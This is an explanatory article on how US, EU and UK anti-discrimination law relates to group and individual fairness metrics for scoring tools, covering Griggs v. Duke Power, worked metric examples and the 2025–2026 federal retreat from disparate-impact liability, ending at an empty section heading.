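# Algorithmic fairness in law: how regulation and group fairness metrics fit together

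## Why anti-discrimination law protects groups, and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, and especially whether they disadvantage people who share a trait such as race, sex or age. People used to make most of these decisions unaided, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to and which defendants to release before trial. A typical system gives each person a score that predicts, for example, whether an applicant will do the job well or a borrower will repay. Someone then acts on the scores by setting a cut-off or working down a ranked list.

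Lawyers and computer scientists developed their approaches to discrimination separately. In the United States, anti-discrimination law dates mainly from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and legislators wrote it with human employers, landlords and lenders in mind. Computer scientists developed *group fairness metrics*, which compare a statistic, such as a selection rate or an error rate, across groups. Anyone who tests a hiring tool needs both, because the law defines what counts as discrimination and the metrics provide much of the evidence. The legal and technical terms overlap considerably, but they aren't exact equivalents.

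A *protected group* is a set of people who share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. For the United States, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) lists race, colour, sex, religion, national origin, citizenship, age, pregnancy, familial status, disability, veteran status and genetic information.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that lacks an adequate justification. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan et al., 2019) gives the example of a lender that decides on credit by ZIP code. The rule doesn't use ethnicity, but some ethnic groups are concentrated in particular ZIP codes, so the refusals may fall mostly on them.

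Disparate impact entered American employment law through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965 the company openly discriminated by race at the plant. Black employees could work only in Labor, one of five departments, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. From 1955 the company required a high school diploma for new hires in every department except Labor. When it ended open segregation in 1965, it extended this rule to transfers out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII (the employment part of the Civil Rights Act) took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for the better departments by passing tests of general intelligence and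 mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued. Neither of the lower courts found a discriminatory purpose, although the dates seemed to suggest one. The company applied the requirements to Black and white employees alike, and it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back for high school training. The Court of Appeals concluded that without a discriminatory purpose there was no violation.

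The Supreme Court reversed, with no dissent. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation", and that it forbade practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". As evidence of the consequences, the Court cited two sets of figures. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, 58% of white test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests, against 6% of Black test-takers. Neither set describes Duke Power's own applicants. An auditor today would want the employer's own data, though the samples from a plant with 95 employees would have been very small.

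The Court's main test was *business necessity*, the defence that a practice is related to the job, so the gap alone did not decide the case. The company had almost no evidence for this defence. A vice president testified that the company adopted the requirements because it judged that they would improve the workforce generally, but nobody had studied whether they predicted performance. White employees who had no diploma and had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotion. The case already showed the structure of a disparate impact claim in 1971. A disparity leads the court to ask whether the practice is justified, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the employer can justify it.

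### Why regulators count by group

The facts of Griggs explain much of why the law is written around groups. Duke Power had kept its Black employees in the Labor department because they were Black, not because it had assessed each of them and found them unsuited to coal handling. A law against exclusion by status has to name the status, and Title VII names race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Court also traced the later gap in diplomas and test results to the inferior education that Black pupils received in segregated schools. By that reasoning, a rule that ignored race could continue the old exclusion without anyone intending it.

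Discriminatory intent is hard to prove. According to *Fairness in AI* (2024), a person who alleges disparate treatment must show that a protected characteristic motivated the worse treatment. An advertisement that says "no women" would prove this, but few employers write one. In Griggs, two courts were not persuaded of intent even though the employer introduced its tests on the day the statute took effect. Intent is even harder to prove with scoring systems, because a statistical model has no motive and its developers may never have handled a column labelled "race". Removing such a column achieves little anyway, because other variables, called *proxies*, often carry the same information. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that discrimination cases have traditionally rested on a causal link between the group, the rule and the harm, and that AI models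 often lack the causal knowledge needed to establish one.

Outcomes are easier to check, because anyone with the records can count them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a test "oblivious" if it needs only three facts about each person: the decision, the true outcome and the group. A regulator or a claimant's expert can therefore run an oblivious test from outside, without the model's code, training data or inputs, which companies often won't release. According to Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, group metrics dominate the technical field partly because of this convenience and partly because comparing groups resembles the reasoning of *indirect discrimination*, the European counterpart of disparate impact. They warn against treating the comparison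 as equivalent to the legal reasoning, since a gap in a statistic neither establishes discrimination nor rules it out.

Protecting groups also makes laws easier to draft, because a legislature that wants to regulate automated decisions can reuse its existing lists of protected traits. New York's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights, for instance, refers to classifications protected by law. But the people an algorithm disadvantages may not share a trait on the list. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* makes this point about EU law, whose list of protected grounds is exhaustive.

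Only one of these reasons, the history of exclusion, is a moral reason to care about groups. The others explain why counting by group is workable, and they would apply equally to groups with no such history.

### Ending disadvantage, or forbidding classification

Lawyers have long disagreed about the purpose of anti-discrimination law. Under the antisubordination view, it exists to end the disadvantage of groups that society has held down. Under the anticlassification view, it exists to stop people from sorting each other by race or sex at all, whichever group benefits. Both views lead to the same conclusion about Duke Power before 1965, because the sorting there produced the disadvantage. They conflict over neutral rules with unequal results, and more sharply over remedies. If an employer notices that its scoring tool favours men and adds points to women's scores, someone who holds the antisubordination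 view may see a repair, while someone who holds the anticlassification view sees a new act of discrimination.

Griggs can be quoted in support of both a group-based and an individual-based reading of Title VII. The Court described the Act's aim as removing barriers that had favoured "an identifiable group of white employees", and it condemned practices that freeze the results of past discrimination. It also stated that Congress outlawed "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority", and that the Act does not require an employer to hire anyone merely for belonging to a minority. The statute's wording leans towards the individual reading, since it forbids an employer to deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of that individual's race.

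In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar (2021), a law professor at the University of Virginia, takes a version of the narrower view that applies directly to metrics. Nachbar argues that discrimination law works as a *side constraint*. It forbids certain ways of deciding and otherwise leaves decision-makers free, without requiring them to maximise a measure of fairness. Legality depends on how someone made the decision, and disparate outcomes are, in Nachbar's words, "generally legally irrelevant". Nachbar therefore considers it extremely problematic under current law to alter a process to produce balanced outcomes.

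This is partly right about Griggs. The Court rejected the diploma rule because the company could not show that it was related to the work. If the company had shown that, the claim would probably have failed despite the same census figures. But "irrelevant" is too strong for that case, because without the gap between groups the company would have had nothing to justify. An employer is generally free to impose a pointless requirement that burdens no protected group. Nachbar also maintains that virtually every anti-discrimination regime requires an inquiry into purpose. Unless "purpose" means the business purpose of the rule, that is hard to reconcile with Griggs, where the Court accepted the finding of innocent intent and still ruled against the company.

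*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* describes this disagreement as a dilemma for anyone who builds a model: a model that takes gender into account would count as disparate treatment, while one that ignores gender may produce a disparate impact if the predicted outcome differs between men and women.

### Bills that require fairness without defining it

*Algorithmic fairness* (Demirchyan, 2025), a perspective article in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* by Greg Demirchyan of the company Fairlogic.ai, examines bills proposed in Congress and several state legislatures in 2023 and 2024. It reports that "not one" of them clearly defines algorithmic fairness or refers to any of the definitions that specialists have developed. This is one author's reading of a selection of bills, not a systematic count, but the examples are telling. The federal No Robot Bosses Act would require employers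 to test an automated system before using it and to verify that it causes no adverse impact, but it does not specify a standard. The New York bill prohibits an "unjustified" difference in treatment or impact without defining "unjustified". California's A.B. 2930 calls for impact assessments but does not specify how an assessor should measure the difference in "differential impact".

Demirchyan worries that a developer will choose whichever definition of fairness its system satisfies, and that a critic will choose one the same system fails. Demirchyan considers the possibility that these bills use "adverse impact" in its long-standing Title VII sense, a difference in the rates at which groups are selected. If so, Demirchyan argues, the bills should state that definition, and their drafters should recognize that several of them also cover healthcare and criminal justice, where equal rates may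 be the wrong requirement. If a life-threatening condition is more common in one group, a diagnostic tool that flags both groups at the same rate will miss some members of that group who have it.

Still, an undefined term in a statute is not always a defect. Title VII contained no metric in 1964 either. The Supreme Court introduced the idea of disparate impact seven years later, and federal agencies then added a numerical rule of thumb. Relying on that process is harder now because a court or agency would have to choose among so many metrics. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports 109 proposed fairness metrics, with more than 20 in wide use. The gap also exists outside America. Grazioso and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify how to measure it.

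### The basic metrics

A few of these metrics are used most often, and one example shows how they differ. A company uses a hiring tool to rank 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and interviews the top 100. Of these, 72 come from A and 28 from B.

The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome, here an interview. It is 72/600, or 12%, for group A and 28/400, or 7%, for group B. If G is a person's group and Ŷ = 1 means that the tool selects that person, the selection rate of group A is the probability P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A), where the vertical bar means "given that".

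*Demographic parity* holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

With 100 interviews available, parity would mean interviewing 10% of each group, which is 60 people from A and 40 from B. The tool selects 12 fewer than that from B. Other authors call the parity condition "statistical parity" or "equal acceptance rates", and some, confusingly, call it just "group fairness".

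Demographic parity does not depend on who was qualified, but the other two metrics do. They use another variable, Y, which equals 1 when a person really has the quality that the tool is meant to predict. The share of a group with Y = 1 is its *base rate*. A company rarely knows Y for all its applicants, so the lower rows of this table are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Group A | Group B |
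| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Interviewed | 72 | 28 |
| Qualified (supposed) | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified and interviewed (supposed) | 50 | 25 |
| Unqualified and interviewed (supposed) | 22 | 3 |

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, sorts people by their true status first and then compares selection rates within each status:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

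For y = 1, this compares *true positive rates*, the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. In the table, that is 25% for both groups (50/200 for A and 25/100 for B). For y = 0, it compares *false positive rates*, the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. That is 5.5% for A (22/400) and 1% for B (3/300), so the tool fails equalized odds, but only on this second comparison. Hardt and colleagues call the first condition alone *equal opportunity* and offer it as a weaker standard for cases where what matters is that qualified people get an equal chance.

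*Predictive parity* turns the condition around. It starts from the people the tool selected and asks what share of them were qualified:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Among the applicants who reached an interview, 50 of 72 from group A were qualified (about 69%), compared with 25 of 28 from group B (about 89%), so predictive parity fails too. A lawyer for group B might cite B's higher share, since it is what one would see if the tool applied a stricter standard to B, though this doesn't prove it did. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that some authors use a more demanding definition, which also requires the share of correct predictions to match among rejected applicants.

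A high false positive rate makes a group worse off in criminal justice but better off in hiring. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines predictive parity for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A positive prediction there means high risk, so a false positive is a person whom the court may treat too harshly. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview.

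These metrics also require different data. The company can compute selection rates as soon as it sends the invitations. To check predictive parity, it must wait to learn how many of the 100 people it interviews are qualified. To check equalized odds, it would also need to know how many of the 900 people it didn't interview were qualified, which it can only estimate.

Demographic parity has long been criticized. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, point out that a company could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice, simply because the developer has little data on one group. They also observe that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. In the hypothetical figures, a third of A and a quarter of B are qualified, so a tool that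 selected exactly the qualified people would violate it. How much this matters depends on the setting. Chouldechova finds demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Chouldechova also proved that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot in general both hold when base rates differ, which matters when a tester has to choose among metrics. Despite the objections, the same few measures remain standard. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), for example, reports gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds for every domain it covers.

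### Individual fairness

All these metrics compare averages, but a person whose group does well on average can still suffer an arbitrary decision. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed *individual fairness*, a standard that does not use groups and instead requires that similar people receive similar treatment.

The formal version has three parts. A function M assigns to each person x a set of probabilities over outcomes, such as a 30% chance of an interview. A distance d(x, y) says how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second distance, D, says how different their probabilities are. Individual fairness holds when, for every pair of people,

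D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Where the only outcomes are interview and no interview, D can be the difference between two people's chances of an interview. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 30% chance, the other must have between 25% and 35%. The hiring tool gives the applicant ranked 100th a 100% chance and the applicant ranked 101st a 0% chance, so D between them is 1, the maximum. The cut-off is unfair by this standard unless those two are as different as any two applicants can be. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with decisions that involve some randomness.

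Individual fairness therefore depends on how the distance d is defined. If d is 0 for every pair of people, the company must run a lottery, and if d is 1 for every pair, it may treat people however it likes. Grazioso and colleagues cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's remark that the precept of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides which similarities matter. Differences between groups also still matter under individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues prove that it produces demographic parity between two groups only if d places the groups close together overall. In North Carolina in 1960, a distance that gave weight to high school diplomas would have placed Black and white men far apart, and a rule that satisfied individual fairness under that distance could have kept them segregated at work.

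Dwork and colleagues expected the distance to come from outside the company, perhaps from a regulator or as a proposal from a civil rights organisation. They counted justifying the assumption that it would be available among the most challenging parts of their framework. Griggs illustrates the difficulty. The parties were in effect arguing over whether a man with a diploma and a man without one are similar for the purpose of running a power station. Settling that comparison for one plant took five years from the first charges to the judgment.

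Researchers have tried to learn the distance from people's judgements instead. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) ask experts questions of the form "is person i more similar to person j or to person k?", which are easier to answer than "how similar are i and j?". They allow for mistaken answers and prove that their algorithm converges on the true distance as the number of people grows. They argue that individual fairness has not been widely used because this distance is missing, and their method does make judgements easier to collect. But it assumes that the answers reflect one true distance. That is plausible for their example of chest X-rays, where the experts are all looking for pneumonia. In hiring, an employer and a rejected applicant may well disagree about which differences matter, and someone would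 have to decide whose answers to use. Legislators drafting a discrimination bill can copy existing lists of protected traits, but they rarely have an agreed distance for even one occupation.

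## Finding the legal test in the United States

The United States has no general statute on algorithmic fairness, so the legal test depends on what a system decides. Title VII covers tools that rank job applicants, the Fair Housing Act covers tools that screen tenants, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers tools that score borrowers. The same gap between groups may therefore support a lawsuit over hiring but not one over lending.

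A tester also has to distinguish the statutes from their enforcement. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been rescinding regulations on disparate impact and dropping investigations into it. Much of the law they used to enforce is still in place, and private claimants can still sue under it.

### The three steps under Title VII

*Griggs* did not fully settle who must prove what. The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about a salmon cannery in Alaska. The cannery workers were mostly nonwhite, and the workers in other jobs were mostly white. An appeals court had accepted those percentages as enough to start a case. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to identify the specific practice that caused the imbalance. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the workers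 then had to disprove. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress required the employer to prove the justification but kept the requirement that workers identify a specific practice.

The amended statute has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law, sets them out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) before arguing for a narrower reading. The hiring tool described earlier, which selected 12% of group A and 7% of group B for interview, shows how the steps would work.

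The rejected applicants from group B must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact", which under Title VII means producing evidence and persuading the court. Their main evidence would be the two selection rates. The make-up of the company's final workforce would not be enough. If the company ranks applicants with the tool and then screens the highest-ranked by phone, the claimants need separate figures for each stage, because the phone calls may have caused the gap.

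The 1991 Act makes an exception that allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. This looks useful for challenging a machine-learned score that combines hundreds of inputs, but an employer could reply that its engineers can remove the inputs one at a time and see what changes.

Title VII does not specify how large the disparity must be. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for comparing selection rates. Courts also consider whether chance could explain the difference.

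If the applicants succeed, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The words "for the position in question" count against a defence as general as Duke Power's, or one that relies on a vendor's study of quite different jobs. Title VII defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity", and much of the current dispute is therefore about how demanding these terms are.

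If the employer proves necessity, the burden returns to the applicants, who can still win by showing that an equally effective practice would have a smaller disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. If the practice is a statistical model, the alternative might be another version of the same model.

A claimant who proves only disparate impact can obtain back pay and a court order against the practice, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available in cases of intentional discrimination.

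The law is also not entirely clear about which groups can bring disparate impact claims. Some scholars, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights in 1981, maintained that white men could not. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this view and relies on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to place an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs. *Ames* concerned disparate treatment, so it does not fully settle the question. But in *Griggs*, the Court had already described the Act as protecting minority and majority groups alike, so a tester would be unwise to leave any group out of the comparison.

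### Age, housing and credit

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court recognised impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), on terms easier for employers than those of Title VII. The employer has to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and claimants can't defeat that defence by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

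Federal appeals courts in Atlanta (2016) and Chicago (2019) held that existing employees can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute but job applicants cannot. Courts elsewhere are not bound by those rulings. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants aged 40 and over proceed collectively in *Mobley v. Workday* with a claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged them. The judge had earlier held that Workday, which supplies the software to employers, could be liable as their agent. Vendors may therefore need to test their hiring software even if they don't use it to hire anyone themselves.

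Housing law has no counterpart to the 1991 amendment. The Fair Housing Act does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court read it into the Act in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). Under that ruling, a claimant must show that the policy itself caused the disparity, and defendants must have "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies". A court can reject that explanation only if the claimant shows that an available alternative would meet the same need with less disparate impact. A "valid interest" sounds like a gentler standard than "business necessity", though the Court described the two as analogous. A landlord defending a tenant-screening score would presumably emphasise the difference in wording.

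Credit law is the least settled. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, marital status and age, but its text does not refer to effects. For decades the "effects test" was in Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute supports it. Mortgage applicants can avoid this problem by relying on the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, but federal law offers no such alternative to people who are refused a credit card.

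### The federal retreat

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order's practical effect in each field depends on whether the liability comes from Congress or from an agency's regulations.

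The change is greatest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many schools and hospitals. Title VI's ban on disparate impact existed only in regulations. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the departments that provide the money. The Justice Department issued a rule rescinding its own disparate-impact provisions in December 2025. Another department took a similar step, effective May 22, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Once a department rescinds its provisions, no one can bring an impact claim under its Title VI rules, for example over an admissions score. Individuals can still sue for intentional discrimination.

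In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published amendments to Regulation B on April 22, 2026, effective July 21. As Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains, the rule expressly eliminates the effects test. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to extend credit to disadvantaged groups.

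A borrower can still argue that the statute itself forbids unjustified impacts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But the Act protects a lender that followed a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably invoke that protection for scores they used after July 21, so a borrower who is right about the statute could still recover nothing.

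At least two lawsuits challenge the new rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy, BLDS and SolasAI sued on May 27 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. BLDS and SolasAI analyse lending models for disparities, so they have a commercial interest in the effects test. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) alleges that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on October 29 in the federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) describes this second suit for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

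### The EEOC and the Uniform Guidelines

Employment differs from both of these fields because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC can decline to enforce that provision but cannot remove it. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the agency has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. It also reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected, citing the growing use of AI in employment decisions and the biases that such tools can contain.

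Applicants must still file a charge with the EEOC before they sue, but they can then go to court without its support. Without that support, they have no investigator with the power to demand records. This is a serious loss in a case about software, because a rejected applicant knows only their own result and needs everyone's results to calculate a selection rate.

The agency also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted them jointly in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has *validated* it by showing, with an accepted method, that it is related to the job.

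The EEOC is withdrawing the Guidelines in two parts. Ogletree, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected a final rule rescinding the interpretive part in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 20 the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have published the final rule by early December. The Guidelines also require employers to keep records that permit analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC planned to repeal that requirement more slowly, through a proposal and public comment.

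Other federal bodies have already acted. In July 2026 the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. On August 21 the Labor Department issued a rule rescinding its regulations for federal contractors, including those that contained the Guidelines, effective October 26 according to HR Daily Advisor. The Labor Department's legal reason was different. According to the Federal Register (2026), its regulations implemented an older executive order on contractors, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025, before the order on disparate impact.

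Ogletree argues that rescinding the Guidelines would matter less than the headlines suggest, because the Guidelines supplied only a method for proving the business necessity defence, which itself comes from the statute. An employer would lose an officially approved way of defending its test but could still be sued over it. Courts might also continue to treat the Guidelines' principles as persuasive, since the principles draw on decades of Supreme Court decisions and research on testing. The firm therefore advises employers to keep collecting data and retain their validation records. Its view that liability survives runs against the interests of its clients, who would gain most from the end of disparate impact.

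### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The opinion reinterprets the statute, which goes further than changing enforcement priorities. Its constitutional premise is that broad disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. To avoid this, the office would treat a disparity as a way to detect hidden intent, and would impose liability only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

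This reading would make every step harder for the claimant:

| | Title VII as amended in 1991 | The 2026 opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparity | The claimant proves that a particular practice caused it | The claimant must also allege specific facts showing causation when the case begins |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The court presumes that common requirements are job related, and a rational link to a valid purpose is enough |
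| Alternative | The claimant needs one only if the employer proves necessity | The claimant must always prove one that is equally effective, taking cost into account |

For a scoring tool, the presumption would probably matter most. An employer whose tool has a disparate impact now needs evidence that the score is related to the work. Under the office's reading, a plausible explanation of why it might be related could be enough.

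The opinion's passage on business necessity is hard to reconcile with Griggs. Its examples of presumptively job-related requirements include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the kinds of requirements Duke Power failed to justify. The office replies that the facts of Griggs carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination, whatever the lower courts found. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on hidden intent.

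The statute's wording also counts against the opinion. It joins two routes for claimants with the word "or", so they can win either because the employer fails to prove necessity or because it refuses a suitable alternative. The office would require every claimant to prove an alternative, which makes the first route useless on its own. The opinion also takes its demanding standard for alternatives partly from Wards Cove, but the 1991 Act directs courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided that case.

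Even so, the Supreme Court may come to agree with the opinion. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it then narrowed section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had also amended to reach discriminatory results. Liability under that section now requires circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The office wants Title VII treated in much the same way.

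Until it does, the opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring notes that it lacks the force of law, that employers can still be liable for disparate impact, and that future defendants are likely to use its arguments. An attorney quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* agrees that private claims remain available. The immediate effect is on the government's own cases, because the EEOC now faces a higher bar to sue on workers' behalf, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

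### State law

Several states have kept or extended their own rules, and Ogletree observes that employers operating in many states increasingly have to meet the strictest jurisdiction's rules in practice.

Colorado attempted the broadest law. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which included both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact. The act covered employment, lending, housing, insurance, education and health care, which federal law divides among several statutes. A Title VII claimant has to show that a practice has already had an impact, but the Colorado duty applied to risks, so a company could breach it by putting a system into use without adequate assessment. Only the state attorney general could enforce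 the act.

The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. A compliance programme built around the 2024 duty of care may not satisfy the new law.

Illinois took a narrower approach by amending its Human Rights Act. Since January 1, 2026, an employer violates the Act if its use of AI in recruitment, hiring or promotion has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. The amendment also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. Employers therefore have to check their models' inputs as well as the results.

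The employment rules of California's civil rights regulator have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 1, 2025. Under these rules, anti-bias testing is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence, as are the quality of the testing and the employer's response to the results. Employers must also keep the related records for four years. The rules therefore give employers a legal reason to test for bias and not to ignore the results.

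New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 that set out how disparate impact works under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules apply to housing and lending as well as employment, so they preserve in state law some of what the CFPB has removed from Regulation B. Connecticut's 2022 data privacy act instead requires a company to assess profiling in advance if it presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact on consumers. The act doesn't cover job applicants, and only the attorney general can enforce it. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

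In the table below, "yes" means a claimant can succeed without proving intent. Every statute listed allows a disparity if the defendant can justify it and no suitable alternative exists.

| Field of use | Statute | Is impact enough without intent? | Who can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Title VII | Yes | Applicants and employees, after filing a charge; the EEOC, which has stopped investigating impact |
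| Employment: age 40 and over | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants | Workers, after filing a charge; the EEOC |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, within the limits of Inclusive Communities | Anyone the practice injures; the federal government |
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed: Regulation B now excludes it | Borrowers and rejected applicants; federal agencies |
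| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | Not in private suits; otherwise only where a department keeps its impact rules | Individuals, for intentional discrimination; the federal government |
| Employment in Illinois | Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes | Workers and applicants, after filing a state charge; the state |
| Employment in California | Fair Employment and Housing Act | Yes | Workers and applicants, after filing a state complaint; the state |
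| Employment, housing and credit in New Jersey | Law Against Discrimination | Yes | Individuals; the state |

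## Finding the legal test in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under both EU and British law, courts first consider a rule's effect on a protected group and then whether the rule is justified. Claimants do not have to prove hidden intent, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would in effect require American claimants to do so. Neither EU nor British law has a counterpart to the four-fifths rule, so a tester cannot look up how large a gap between groups is too large.

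As in America, the protected traits vary with the field of use. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, describes four EU directives. One covers race and ethnic origin in employment, welfare, education, and goods and services. Two cover sex, one at work and the other in goods and services, though the latter excludes advertising, media content and education. The last covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. A credit score that disadvantages disabled borrowers therefore falls outside all four. Directives set only a minimum, and many member states go further, so a tester also has to check national law.

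### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. It is the closest EU counterpart to disparate treatment, but the claimant does not have to prove intent. The employer's only defence is an exception in the legislation, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

Under the directive on sex equality at work, an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" is *indirect discrimination* if it would put one sex at "a particular disadvantage" compared with the other, unless it is objectively justified, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The other directives use similar wording. A cut-off on a score is an apparently neutral criterion.

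In a claim over the hiring tool that interviewed 12% of group A and 7% of group B, rejected applicants from group B first present evidence of the gap. If that evidence is enough for the court to presume discrimination, the employer must either show that something unrelated to the protected trait caused the gap or justify the tool. Applicants have no general right to see other candidates' data, but if the employer refuses to provide information, the court may count that against it.

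### How large a gap is enough

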